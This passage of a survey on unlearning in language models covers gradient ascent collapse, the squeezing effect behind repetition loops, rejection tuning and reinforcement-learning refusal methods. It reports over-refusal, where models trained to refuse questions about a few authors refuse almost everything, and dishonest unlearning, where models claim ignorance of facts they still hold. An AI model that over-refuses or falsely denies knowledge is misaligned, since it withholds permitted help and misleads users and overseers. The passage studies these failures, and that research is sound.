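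The damage also depended on the kind of text forgotten. Jang and colleagues had the 1.3-billion-parameter model forget eight passages from one source at a time, always with ten passes. Forgetting company emails lowered the average classification score by 0.4 points, computer code by 1.1, biomedical papers by 2.8 and the background sections of patents by 4.5. They observe that forgetting continuous English prose tended to do more harm than forgetting text with a fixed pattern, which fits Eldan and Russinovich's argument. Court opinions appear to be an exception, at 1.1 points, but the model had also forgotten them less completely than the other sources.

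*Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) extends the point beyond language models. If the forget set is a random sample of the training data, a model retrained without it should do as well on it as on any other unseen data. The forget set and the test data come from the same distribution, so pushing performance on the forget set below that level must also lower performance on the test data. The paper shows that even simple correlations between the forget set and the retain set can make ascent fail. In logistic regression, a basic classification method, alternating ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set can move the model steadily further from the retrained one.

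### Collapse

In the best-known demonstration of this outcome, from 2024, Zhang and colleagues applied gradient ascent to a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had learned about the TOFU authors, and tested it repeatedly during training. Model utility quickly dropped to zero. Forget quality, which measures resemblance to the retrained model, rose briefly and then fell as well. It peaked at the sixth training step when the task was to forget two authors, and never reached the customary threshold of 0.05 when the task was to forget 10 or 20.

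Forget quality can fall even as the model forgets more, because it measures how closely the unlearned model's truth ratios match those of the retrained model. The retrained model has seen no data about these authors, but it still assigns some answers a higher probability than others. The first few steps of gradient ascent bring the unlearned model's truth ratios closer to the retrained model's. Later steps push them past those values and damage the model too much for it to resemble one that never learned the material.

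The sampled answers also became "narr narr narr", even when the question was who the first president of the United States was, which has nothing to do with the invented authors. Zhang and colleagues called this state catastrophic collapse. They proposed negative preference optimisation as a remedy and proved that, in a simple model, it drifts away far more slowly than gradient ascent.

The same pattern appeared in later experiments on newer models. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tracked the margin in log-probability between the correct token and its strongest competitor. Under gradient ascent on TOFU, this margin fell without limit, utility collapsed within tens of steps, and the model produced noise.

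In *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, on 60 invented authors. Each author had a distinctive phrase, and the researchers tested whether the model could complete it. After 100 steps of gradient ascent, the model still produced the phrase in about 87% of cases. After 400, 800 and 1,600 steps, it failed all 360 tests, which covered both these phrases and ordinary questions about the authors. The forgotten material was missing from its reasoning as well as its answers. A score of zero alone does not prove that the text was unreadable, but Li and colleagues identify the result as the collapse that Zhang and colleagues had described.

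A collapsed model can even seem to admit ignorance. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained with methods related to gradient ascent, among which it classes negative preference optimisation, tend to output repeated symbols. Gu and colleagues also gave the models multiple-choice questions with "I don't know" as an extra option. Some chose it very often when it stayed in the same position, but the rate dropped towards chance when the options were shuffled, because the models had been choosing a position on the list regardless of what it contained.

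### What a retain term changes

A retain term adds an opposing force. With the ordinary prediction loss as the retain term, the total becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ell_{\text{forget}} + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{retain}}$$

When gradient ascent lowers the probability of a word that also appears in the retain set, the retain loss on that word rises, and training on that loss pushes the probability back up. This push gets stronger as the probability falls, so the model can settle at a point where the two effects cancel.

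The total still has no lower limit, because the forget loss can rise forever and the retain loss, which cannot fall below zero, does not cap it. With λ = 1, a model that raises its forget loss from 10 to 20 lowers the total even if its retain loss rises by 9, which would multiply its perplexity on the retain set by about 8,000. A retain term can create a point where training settles, but it does not guarantee one.

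Zhao and colleagues' analysis of linear regression shows how narrow the safe range can be. Take a forget set with a single example, and let $k$ measure how distinctive it is compared with the retain data. If training settles, the model's error on that example is the retrained model's error multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho k}$$

With $k = 0.5$, an ascent strength of ρ = 1 doubles the error and ρ = 1.8 multiplies it by ten. At ρ = 2 the formula breaks down because training no longer has an equilibrium. How much of the extra error spreads to other outputs depends on how closely the retain examples resemble the forgotten one, so a setting that is harmless for one forget set can do severe damage with another.

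In experiments with language models, a retain term helps but is not reliable. Yin and colleagues find that it can hold gradient ascent at a stable point, but their model with 8 billion parameters still lost its general abilities. In Zhang and colleagues' two-author test, gradient ascent with a retain term reached its best forget quality at the sixth step, as it did without one, and then declined sharply. The term also protects only what the retain set represents, so a retain set about other invented authors would do little to preserve the ability to write a recipe.

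### Why early stopping is hard to set

Stopping gradient ascent after the useful early steps but before the later ones damage the model is difficult, because the right moment is hard to predict. Zhang and colleagues found that it varied greatly between forgetting tasks, with no pattern they could discern. In Jang and colleagues' experiments, it varied even between single passages, with the 1.3-billion-parameter model needing between 4 and 10 steps. A higher learning rate made the model forget faster but damaged it substantially, while a lower one failed to reach the threshold within ten passes. In Li and colleagues' audit, the whole transition took place between steps 100 and 400, so a developer who tested the model only at those two points would have missed it.

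It is harder to choose when to stop with a large forget set, because the model unlearns some texts faster than others. Jang and colleagues stopped when the average over the set had fallen far enough. By then some passages may have been well past the threshold while others had not reached it, and gradient ascent pushes hardest on those already past it.

Developers also have no clear point at which to stop. Ideally, they would stop when the model's loss on the forget set matched that of a model retrained without that data, but they use gradient ascent to avoid retraining. Even matching that loss would not guarantee the same outputs. Zhao and colleagues trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, had them unlearn one class of digit with several methods, and matched their forget loss to that of a retrained network. The networks' outputs still differed considerably, both from one another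 and from the retrained network's. The average loss measures how unlikely the right answer has become, but not what the model produces instead.

*H2DF* (2026) builds the stopping rule into the loss. Each forget-set example has a target $a$ for its prediction loss $s$, and the ascent on that example has the weight

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{a-s}{\tau}\right)$$

where σ is the sigmoid function and τ sets how gradually the weight changes. With a target of 3 and τ = 0.5, an example with a loss of 1 has a weight of 0.98, close to plain gradient ascent. At a loss of 3 the weight is 0.5, and at 5 it is only 0.02. An optional upper target pulls the loss back down if it has risen too far. For news articles, the method aims for the loss that the model has on comparable articles it was never trained on, much like Jang and colleagues' threshold but applied to each text separately. This removes the incentive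 to keep raising the loss. It does not limit how far a single step can change the model, so ordinary words can still suffer before the loss reaches its target.

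## Why the suppressed model repeats itself

Gradient ascent lowers the probability of the forget-set answer without specifying a replacement, so the model's output depends on which other tokens gain that probability.

### Where the freed probability goes

Suppose a model has four possible next tokens, A, B, C and D, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, and gradient ascent suppresses A. With a step size of 1, the first step lowers A's logit by 0.40 (one minus its probability) and raises the others by their own probabilities, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02. Three steps change the probabilities as follows:

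| | A (suppressed) | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Step 1 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Step 2 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Step 3 | 0.07 | 0.84 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

B ends up with a probability of 0.84. It would have reached only 0.69 if B, C and D had kept their original proportions, but the update gives likelier tokens a larger push. C and D end up slightly less likely than they started.

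Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect: when training pushes one answer down, the freed probability gathers on the answers that were already most likely. For a simple classifier with a softmax output, they prove that a step against one output always lowers its probability and always raises that of the likeliest remaining output. The fate of the other outputs depends on the starting distribution and on which output the training suppresses. The four-token model shows this after three steps:

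| Starting probabilities (A, B, C, D) | Suppressed token | After three steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | A | 0.01, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.08, 0.02 | A | 0.07, 0.84, 0.07, 0.01 |
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.08, 0.02 | D | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02, 0.0002 |

When all tokens start with equal probability, the other tokens share the freed probability equally. In the last row, D started with a probability of only 0.02, yet A gained 0.27, almost all of it from B and C, which the training did not target.

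*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) explains the repetition. Training can shrink D's share of the softmax total by lowering D's logit or by enlarging the total. Raising the largest logit enlarges the total most, which shrinks the share of every token except the one with that logit.

Ren and Sutherland saw the same pattern in a simulated classifier with 50 outputs, seven of which were fairly likely. When they pushed down the most likely output, its probability went to three of the other likely ones, and the rest barely changed. When they pushed down an output with a probability of about one in 100,000 instead, the most likely output rose sharply and all the others fell, including the other fairly likely ones. The effect was more obvious with 1,000 outputs.

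Gradient ascent on a memorised answer should therefore move from the mild form of squeezing to the severe one. At first the answer is very likely, and most of the probability it loses goes to the second most likely token. Later the answer is already unlikely, but the loss still pushes it down with almost full force, and each further step moves probability from many other tokens to the most likely one.

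### From one token to a loop

A loop requires the same token to be the most probable at one position after another, including the positions that follow the token itself. Changing the most probable token at one position is not enough. If training makes "Carrie" less probable after the words "His first novel was", and "Christine" is the next most probable continuation, the model writes a fluent false sentence.

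Shared parameters can bring this about. In the simplified model that Ren analyses, the network turns the text so far into a list of numbers $h$, and each token's logit is the dot product of $h$ with that token's own list of weights. Suppose an ascent step of size $\eta$ trains on a text with features $h$. For any token $j$ other than the suppressed one, the step changes the logit in a different text, with features $h'$, by

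$$\Delta z_j(h') = \eta\, p_j\,(h \cdot h')$$

where $p_j$ is the token's probability in the text used for training. If the two texts have similar features, the dot product is positive and a token that gains in one also gains in the other. A forget set can contain thousands of token positions, so a token that is fairly likely at many of them receives many small pushes in the same direction.

No step suppresses a token that never occurs in the forget set, so the steps on similar texts only push it up. This might be why the leading token can be an odd fragment such as "narr". The explanation is less convincing for "at", an ordinary word that probably occurs in many forget-set answers.

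Ren tested whether negative training makes the same tokens more likely across contexts, using a tiny model that predicts each of 16 tokens from the one before it. Training that only raised the probability of random sequences left the predictions flatter. Ren then paired each of these sequences with another whose probability was lowered with equal strength. The predictions became more peaked after every preceding token, and the probability tended to collect on the same few tokens, although the most likely token sometimes changed during training.

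Whether a leading token produces a loop also depends on the decoding method. If a token has a probability of 0.84 at every position and the model samples at random, the chance of 50 in a row is about one in 6,000. At a probability of 0.99, the chance is 61%. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, produces a loop in both cases. It would do so even at 0.30 if no other token were more likely, so a model tested with greedy decoding can repeat a token without a break even when its probabilities are not very concentrated.

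### How a loop sustains itself

Language models produced repetitive loops long before anyone tried unlearning. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2020) studied the problem in models that had not undergone unlearning. They found that choosing the most likely text works poorly for open-ended writing, and that sampling at random works better if the model first discards its least likely tokens, whose probabilities are unreliable.

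Repetition also makes further repetition more likely. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) tested this by repeating a sentence such as "I love oranges." several times, adding "I love", and measuring the probability of "oranges". A single earlier copy raised the probability of repeating the sentence in over 90% of cases, and further copies raised it more. The paper attributes this to the model using the preceding text to predict the next word and giving high probability to words already used. People tend to avoid repeating a sentence because the repeat adds no information.

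*DharmaOCR* (2026) describes this as positive feedback and argues that the decoding method is not the only cause of loops. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, trace loops to the training data. They found that loops in the output correlated strongly with repetition in the data, and became much rarer when the model had to ignore some of the repeated words during training. The two explanations are compatible, since repetitive data could teach a model to copy from its context.

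Suppression may therefore only need to start the loop in an unlearned model. Once the model has written "at" two or three times, its ordinary tendency to copy can keep the repetition going. It assigns the word a higher probability with each repetition, which is also why perplexity does not detect the problem. A reply of 200 identical words therefore does not show that training had made the word very likely at the start of the answer.

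### What squeezing predicts for preference tuning

In the simplified model, if the upward and downward pushes of direct preference optimisation (DPO) act after the same words and with equal strength, their side effects on other tokens cancel. The preferred token's logit rises, the rejected token's falls and the others don't change.

Ren points out that this cancellation fails once the answers diverge. If the preferred answer begins "I think" and the rejected one "I don't believe", the later tokens follow different words, and the squeezing from the rejected answer accumulates over the rest of the sequence. NPO has no preferred answer, so it has no upward push to cancel these side effects, even at the start.

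The theory predicts the most squeezing when the rejected answer is one the model would almost never give. This is common in DPO because the answers usually come from people or other models. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images as well as text, reaches a similar conclusion about rejected answers that the model can already easily tell apart from the preferred ones. Their contribution to the gradient can stay large and noisy even when the loss is small.

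Ren and Sutherland tested the prediction on two families of small language models, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained the models on 5,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. For 500 of these prompts, they also tracked the likelihood of paraphrases of both answers, answers to other questions, unrelated English sentences and random words. Nearly all of these became less likely during DPO, and eventually the preferred answers did too.

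To find the missing probability, the researchers fed the model the preferred answer one token at a time and recorded the probability of its top-ranked token at each position. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Ordinary training on the preferred answers raised the log-probability of those answers by less, from −130 to −90. The top-ranked tokens do not necessarily form a sensible sentence, but a model that puts so much probability on its top choices is more likely to repeat phrases.

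In a second experiment, Ren and Sutherland made the rejected answers more likely before DPO by first training the model on both the preferred and the rejected answers. They then ran DPO as usual. The top-ranked tokens gained less probability, and the other answers lost it more slowly. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred this model's replies to the standard model's in 69% of comparisons, and Claude 3 did so in 60%. These comparisons excluded degenerate replies, so they do not measure repetition. Ren inspected replies and reports that both models still produced loops, but that the modified training reduced them.

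The loops Ren prints are whole phrases. One reply repeatedly thanks the user "for using me", and another asks a long series of questions beginning "What if it makes you". These loops are much closer to normal English than "narr narr narr", and they are more consistent with a model that keeps returning to a few phrases than with one in which the same token is the most likely in every context.

### Paraphrases under NPO, loops under gradient ascent

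Squeezing can also leave the forbidden fact in place. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to forget 20 of the invented TOFU authors, then examined its answers under greedy decoding. They report that gradient ascent and NPO failed in very different ways.

When asked about the professions of Takashi Nakamura's parents, the original model answered that his father was a mechanic and his mother a florist. After gradient ascent, the model repeated the word "always" for the whole reply. The probability of the original answer, the ROUGE score and a rescaled truth ratio were all 0.00, the best possible value.

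Li and colleagues asked a model which language Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in after applying NPO. The original answer was that she typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience, and the unlearned model replied, "She mainly writes in English." The probability of the original wording had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06, and the ROUGE score from 1.00 to 0.20. The reply kept only "writes", "in" and "English" from the original answer, but "English" was the fact the model was supposed to forget. They call this spurious unlearning.

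To check whether the second failure was typical, the researchers sampled a range of answers from the original model and sorted them by probability into the top 20%, the next 40% and the bottom 40%. A judge model rated how closely each group matched the meaning of the original answers. The top group matched best, and the NPO model's answers scored only slightly below it and above the middle group.

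The NPO model's answers were much more similar to the originals than those of a model retrained without the 20 authors. Any sensible answer to a question about someone's language will resemble the right one to some degree, but the retrained model's lower similarity shows that this does not fully explain the NPO model's result.

Li and colleagues then tracked the probability of each group during unlearning. Under both methods, the most likely group at first gained probability as the exact forget-set answers lost it. Its probability stayed high throughout training under NPO, but later collapsed under gradient ascent.

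The four-token model explains the early gain if B stands for a paraphrase of A, but it does not fully explain the later collapse. Li and colleagues sampled all three groups of answers before unlearning, so the groups probably did not include an answer that just repeats "always". Their curves therefore show the sensible answers losing probability, but not whether that probability then gathered on one token or spread over many.

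They also tested the explanation by changing the loss. One version of their method suppresses the $k$ likeliest tokens along with the forget-set token $y$, by replacing the single target with a mixture:

$$t = (1-\lambda)\,e_y + \lambda\, q$$

Here $e_y$ puts all the weight on the forget-set token, $q$ is the model's own distribution over its $k$ most likely tokens, and λ sets how much weight those tokens receive. In the four-token example with λ = 0.5 and $k$ = 2, the first step raises B's logit by 0.13 instead of 0.30. It also lowers A's logit by only 0.23 instead of 0.40, so forgetting takes longer. The other version samples whole answers that the model is confident in and adds them to the forget set.

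With either version, the most likely group fell along with the forget-set answers and never rose. This supports the claim that the earlier rise came from squeezing. Most improvements in benchmark scores were small. When the 1-billion-parameter model had to forget 20 authors, a combined score for forgetting and usefulness was 0.61 with whole sampled answers and 0.58 with NPO, compared with 0.64 for the retrained model.

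### When probability scatters

ReLearn, the 2025 study that rated the fluency of unlearned models, explains the damage differently. Xu and colleagues looked at the five most likely next tokens before and after unlearning, and describe what they found as a "probability seesaw".

Before unlearning, Llama 2 had several likely candidate tokens. After NPO, the token that had been second most likely became the most likely, and it could still lead to a sensitive answer. After gradient ascent, the probability was spread over apparently random tokens. Xu and colleagues infer that training first suppresses the original top token and then the tokens that replace it. Gemma 2 started with a single dominant token, and unlearning left the probability spread more evenly over random tokens.

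The NPO result matches the four-token example, and the Gemma result is also compatible with squeezing. How the freed probability is divided depends on how uneven the other tokens' probabilities are. If A starts at 0.97 and B, C and D at 0.01 each, the three share it equally. But this even spread is unstable, because if B is even slightly ahead of C, each ascent step pushes B up more than C and widens the gap. At a single position taken alone, probability should therefore become concentrated if ascent continues long enough.

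The spread in Llama 2 after gradient ascent is harder to explain. At any one position, the ascent loss suppresses only the forget-set token and raises the probability of whichever token has replaced it as the most likely, so it cannot by itself bring the replacement down. Training at other positions might, if the replacement is the forget-set token there. The retain term might too, since these models were also training on retain-set answers.

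Xu and colleagues also translated the output of each layer into tokens to see how the prediction forms. The prompt was "Carlos Rivera's mailing address is", about one of their invented people. The untouched model's layers produced general words such as "address" and "location" as well as "Colomb", part of the answer. The model trained with ReLearn produced "located", "address" and "Carlos" in its middle and later layers.

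The NPO model still produced "address" before layer 20, but after that layer it repeated "at" and showed no related knowledge. Predictions from the NPO and gradient ascent models also shifted abruptly between layers, while those from the untouched and ReLearn models changed gradually. In this example, the damaged model seems to process the question normally at first and go wrong only in the later layers, where Xu and colleagues expect it to recall facts and choose the next word.

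"At" is a natural word in a sentence about where someone lives or how to reach them. It could have started as a likely alternative and then spread to positions where it made no sense. That would fit the squeezing account, although one prompt is not enough to establish it.

A further analysis traced the strongest connections the models used while answering. Gradient ascent and NPO had strengthened some connections tied to the form of the question, such as "How does ... background ...?", while ReLearn had weakened connections tied to the sensitive names. If the damage depends on how a question is phrased, it would also affect similar questions about people the model should remember.

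### Loops and fragments

Concentration most directly explains a loop of one word, because the same token has to be the most likely at every position. It also explains the phrase loops after DPO and, in a milder form, the answer "She mainly writes in English". Flattening better fits fragmented text that jumps between unrelated words. When many tokens are almost equally likely, a small change in context can change which one is most likely, and random sampling produces a jumble.

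The same method can apparently produce either kind of damage. NPO with the cross-entropy retain term gave Llama 2 a perplexity of 1.46 on the KnowUnDo forget set, which is consistent with loops. When Xu and colleagues used it on TOFU with the same model, the perplexity was above ten million, and GPT-4o rated the replies as almost unreadable, with a fluency score of 1.25. A few extreme replies may account for the average perplexity on TOFU, but it would have stayed low if the replies were all loops.

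The gradient ascent results for Llama 2 seem to conflict. The chart of likely tokens shows scattered probability, yet the replies repeat "at" and have a perplexity below 2. Self-reinforcement could reconcile these results if the model samples its first word from a nearly flat distribution and then keeps copying it.

The existing evidence does not show whether this explanation or concentration from the start is correct. Ren and Sutherland's proof covers one training step in a simple classifier, and their language-model experiments used DPO on ordinary preference data rather than for unlearning. A direct test would measure the entropy of the next-token distribution at the first word of a looping reply and again after several repetitions. The entropy would be low at both points if squeezing had already concentrated the probability, but high at the first word and low later if the model had drawn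 a word from a flattened distribution and then copied it.

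## Rejection tuning: training the model to say it does not know

Gradient ascent leaves the replacement for a forget-set answer to chance, whereas rejection tuning supplies one, a refusal such as "I'm not sure".

### From questions to refusals

The developer first needs questions. TOFU's forget set already consists of them, but a plain-text forget set has to be converted into questions. Gu and colleagues wanted a model to lose knowledge from biology papers that could help someone make a weapon, so they had another language model turn the papers into multiple-choice questions, aiming for about 10,000.

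The next step is to replace each answer with a refusal. Maini and colleagues used a list of 100, including "I'm not certain about that" and "That's a blind spot in my knowledge". The model then trains on the new pairs, usually with a retain term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IDK}} = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim D_f,\; r\sim D_{\text{IDK}}}\big[\ell(q,r)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(q,a)\sim D_r}\big[\ell(q,a)\big]$$

Here $r$ is a refusal from the list $D_{\text{IDK}}$, and $D_r$ is the retain set. Maini and colleagues drew one retain example for every forget example and made five passes over the forget set.

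Maini and colleagues called this method "Preference Optimization" because direct preference optimisation (DPO) had inspired it, and the name still causes confusion. DPO with a refusal as the preferred answer also explicitly lowers the probability of the original answer, which rejection tuning never uses. Maini and colleagues also tried DPO, but found it unstable and difficult to optimise.

A developer could also add an instruction to the prompt, such as "If anyone asks about Stephen King, say you do not know." This leaves the parameters unchanged, so anyone who has them can run the model without the instruction. Maini and colleagues regard such methods as prompt engineering that gives no real privacy. After rejection tuning, the model refuses without any instruction.

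### A loss with a floor

Because rejection tuning is ordinary training, its loss cannot fall below zero and its pushes fade as the refusal becomes likely. Take the four-token example from the previous section, and let D be the first token of a refusal. With a step size of 1, training on D changes the probabilities as follows:

| | A (original answer) | B | C | D (refusal) | Next push on D's logit |
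|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Step 1 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Step 3 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Step 5 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Under gradient ascent, the freed probability went to B, whatever B happened to be. Here it goes to the token the developer chose.

When each refusal is drawn at random from a set of 100, the loss cannot reach zero because the model cannot predict which one will be drawn. The loss is lowest when the model gives each refusal a probability of 1/100. The total loss is then ln 100, or about 4.6, which is roughly 0.5 per token for a refusal of nine tokens.

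The output stays grammatical because every training target is a normal English sentence, so training makes ordinary words more likely in places where they belong. Although the loss has a lower bound, training can still damage the model in other ways, such as teaching it to refuse far more than the developer intended.

### Over-refusal

In *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 to refuse questions about ten of the fictitious authors in the TOFU benchmark. The table gives ROUGE scores for the usual retain term and for answer preservation, a replacement they designed.

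| Retain term | Forgotten authors | Other invented authors | Real authors | World facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prediction loss | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Answer preservation | 0.03 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

With the ordinary retain term, a model trained to refuse questions about ten fictional people refused almost everything, including questions about world facts such as where to find the Eiffel Tower.

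However, on questions about the other invented authors, the model still gave each correct token an average probability of 0.74, given the correct tokens before it. Yuan and colleagues explain that rejection tuning mainly raises the probability of refusals and has little effect on the original answers. Because the forget-set and retain-set questions look alike, refusals become likely for both.

The position of the change within the reply probably matters too, because a refusal and an answer usually differ from the first token. Training on "I'm not sure" makes a reply less likely to begin with "His", but gives the model no example of what should follow "His first novel was". If the probability of the first token of a 20-token answer fell to zero and the others stayed at 0.95, the average token probability would still be 0.90. This would also explain why rejection-tuned Llama 3 refused RWKU's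 questions but could still fill the gaps in the benchmark's sentences.

It may also explain why the ordinary retain term is weak. Suppose a model starts its reply to a retain-set question with a refusal 90% of the time, but would complete the correct answer perfectly once it had started. The loss on the first token is −ln 0.1, or 2.3. Averaged over 20 tokens, that is only 0.12, so the retain loss is low even though nine in ten replies are refusals.

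Answer preservation compares the whole answer with a whole refusal on each retain-set question:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AP}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \sigma\!\left(-\beta \ln \frac{p(r\mid q)}{p(a\mid q)}\right)\right]$$

Its gradient raises the answer and lowers the refusal, both with the weight

$$W = \frac{1}{1+\big(p(a\mid q)/p(r\mid q)\big)^{\beta}}$$

Yuan and colleagues set β to 0.1. If the answer is $e^{40}$ times as likely as the refusal, which is plausible for a memorised answer, the weight is only 0.02. It rises to 0.5 when the two are equally likely, so the loss acts most strongly where refusals have become likely relative to answers. Although the loss lowers the probability of refusals, it does not keep pushing without limit as gradient ascent does, because the weight shrinks as the answer becomes more likely relative to the refusal.

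Answer preservation depends on having enough retain data. When Yuan and colleagues removed the invented authors in batches of 20 until only a tenth of the data remained, utility fell almost to zero even with answer preservation. The model could still answer questions about the remaining invented authors, but it did worse on real authors and world facts. Adding unrelated instructions to keep the retain set at 2,000 examples largely prevented this.

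Refusal also spreads more to some kinds of questions than to others. In another experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 3 to refuse questions about 20 real people. With the ordinary retain term, its ROUGE score on questions about other people fell from 0.78 to almost zero. Its accuracy fell from 51% to 25% on TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, but only from 76% to 75% on school mathematics problems. Yuan and colleagues suspect that TriviaQA suffered because its questions have a similar format to those in the forget set.

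The same loss can produce a model that refuses almost everything or one that refuses very little, depending on the training settings. Yuan and colleagues repeated the ten-author test with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the parameters. Utility rose from zero to 0.75, but the forgetting score fell from 0.80 to 0.26, which suggests that the model was still answering most questions about the authors it was meant to forget.

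Maini and colleagues saw a related instability during training. Utility first dropped sharply while forget quality improved, then gradually recovered while forget quality declined. They think this happened because training balanced the forget and retain losses poorly.

Rejection tuning can also make a model worse at following instructions. When Gu and colleagues applied it with answer preservation to Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, its instruction-following score on commonsense questions fell from 99% to 27%. Its score on the multiple-choice exam MMLU fell only from 58.5 to 57.5. A second model, with 8 billion parameters, still followed instructions 100% of the time.

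### Whether "I do not know" is true

A fluent refusal can be false. Maini and colleagues' list of refusals includes "My training didn't cover that information", which is false for every question in their forget set because they had just trained the model on the answers. "I can't provide any information on that topic" is a weaker claim that could be true of a model that retains the fact but no longer states it.

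Retraining would not usually make the model admit ignorance either. Yuan and colleagues examined a model that had not been trained on 20 of the invented authors, and GPT-4o classified 74% of that model's answers about them as hallucinations, meaning direct answers that contradict the facts. Asked about one author's parents, the model answered that the father was a makeup artist and the mother a research scientist. The correct answer was that the father was a civil engineer and the mother was unemployed. Yuan and colleagues prefer refusals partly because people might believe and repeat such inventions.

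Gu and colleagues define unlearning as honest if the model stays useful and honest on retained knowledge, and if it has really lost the knowledge in the forget set and consistently acknowledges this. They count it as dishonest if the model confidently reproduces the forgotten fact, makes up a substitute, or refuses once and then answers when someone rephrases the question or gently presses it.

They tested this with biology questions from WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Accuracy on the multiple-choice version shows whether the model still has the knowledge, and random guessing would score 25%. On the open-ended version, they counted refusals and then asked each model that had refused, "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" They treated a "yes" or a second refusal as consistent.

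Rejection tuning with answer preservation failed on every measure with the 8-billion-parameter model. Unlearning lowered the model's accuracy only from 71.1% to 70.7%. The model refused only 15% of the open questions, and it kept refusing after the follow-up in only 35% of those cases. In the multiple-choice test with shuffled options, the rejection-tuned version of Zephyr chose "I don't know" 22% of the time. When an irrelevant sentence replaced that option, the model chose it 20% of the time, so the meaning of the option made little difference.

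The accuracy figure is strong evidence that the knowledge remained. The follow-up is harder to interpret, because Gu and colleagues had trained the model on sentences such as "I cannot provide information about biological weapons or bioterrorism", which are refusals to help rather than claims of ignorance. If the model then answers "no" when asked whether it is sure it doesn't know, that answer may be accurate.

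Gu and colleagues also tried suppressing the knowledge before teaching the refusal. They first applied RMU, the method that pushes internal activations in a random direction, and then either rejection tuning or their own method, ReVa. To build ReVa, they asked the RMU model 20 unanswerable questions, such as how many neurons a particular John Smith has in his brain, and averaged its internal activations just before it replied. They then trained the model so that forget-set texts produced activations close to this average. The results for Zephyr were as follows:

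| Method | Refused at first | Refused and stayed consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| RMU, then rejection tuning | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |

ReVa lowered the model's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions from 65% to 31%, close to chance, so when the model said it did not know, that was much closer to the truth. When ReVa was used without RMU first, accuracy stayed at 65% and the model refused only about 2% of questions. In a separate test with rephrased follow-up questions, even the full method's refusal rate fell from 64% in the first round to 25% in the fifth.

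Consistency does not prove honesty, since a model can keep repeating a false claim of ignorance, or abandon a true one because the user seems doubtful. Gu and colleagues accept that stable refusal is necessary but not sufficient for honesty. Accuracy on the same material is the more important check, although a low score does not rule out knowledge that another test could reveal.

### Refusal by reinforcement learning

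Rejection tuning trains the model to copy refusals that someone else wrote, whereas reinforcement learning scores replies the model writes itself. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several replies to the same question, a reward function scores each one, and training makes the above-average replies more likely and the others less likely. The model learns nothing from a group of replies that all get the same score.

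RULE, a method from 2025, starts with rejection tuning and then uses GRPO to teach the model where to stop refusing. The GRPO stage mixes questions about the target with similar questions about other people. It rewards refusals on questions about the target. On the other questions, it rewards replies that do not refuse and that overlap with the correct answer.

Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replay What Matters*, found that many questions soon became easy, while those near the boundary stayed difficult. Their version, Re-RULE, stores groups of replies with a low average reward and trains on them again later, which adds 5–11% to the training time. They tested it on RWKU with Llama 3, and also scored how natural the replies to forget-set questions were:

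| Model | Forget set: gaps | Forget set: questions | Related facts | Readability | Helpfulness | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 85.6 | 70.3 | 87.6 | 94.0 | 26.4 | 91.5 |
| RULE, refusal training only | 77.1 | 43.0 | 77.4 | 90.7 | 34.8 | 94.8 |
| RULE, both stages | 28.0 | 16.8 | 73.7 | 99.6 | 71.9 | 95.7 |
| Re-RULE | 26.5 | 13.1 | 74.1 | 95.2 | 56.3 | 94.7 |

The reinforcement stage made the model withhold facts on the gap sentences too, where refusal training had achieved little. Scores on related facts, which had already dropped, fell slightly further. Re-RULE suppressed more than RULE, but its replies scored lower for naturalness, mostly because of a lower helpfulness score.

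The truthfulness score does not show whether the refusals are honest. After refusal training alone, the model scored 94.8 for truthfulness but still filled most of the gaps, so it could evidently claim not to know facts it knew and lose few points.

Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, studied how the choice of reward shapes a model's behaviour. They argue that a model asked about a forgotten person should, where possible, say something useful about the wider subject without revealing the facts. They trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes on ten RWKU targets, including Karl Marx and Serena Williams, and compared four rewards:

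- The forbidden-terms reward is 1 if the reply contains no term on a list connected with the target, and 0 otherwise.
- The anti-refusal reward uses the same list but gives more to replies that a classifier does not regard as refusals.
- The rubric reward relies on a judge model, which gives full marks to a useful reply on the broader subject that leaks nothing.
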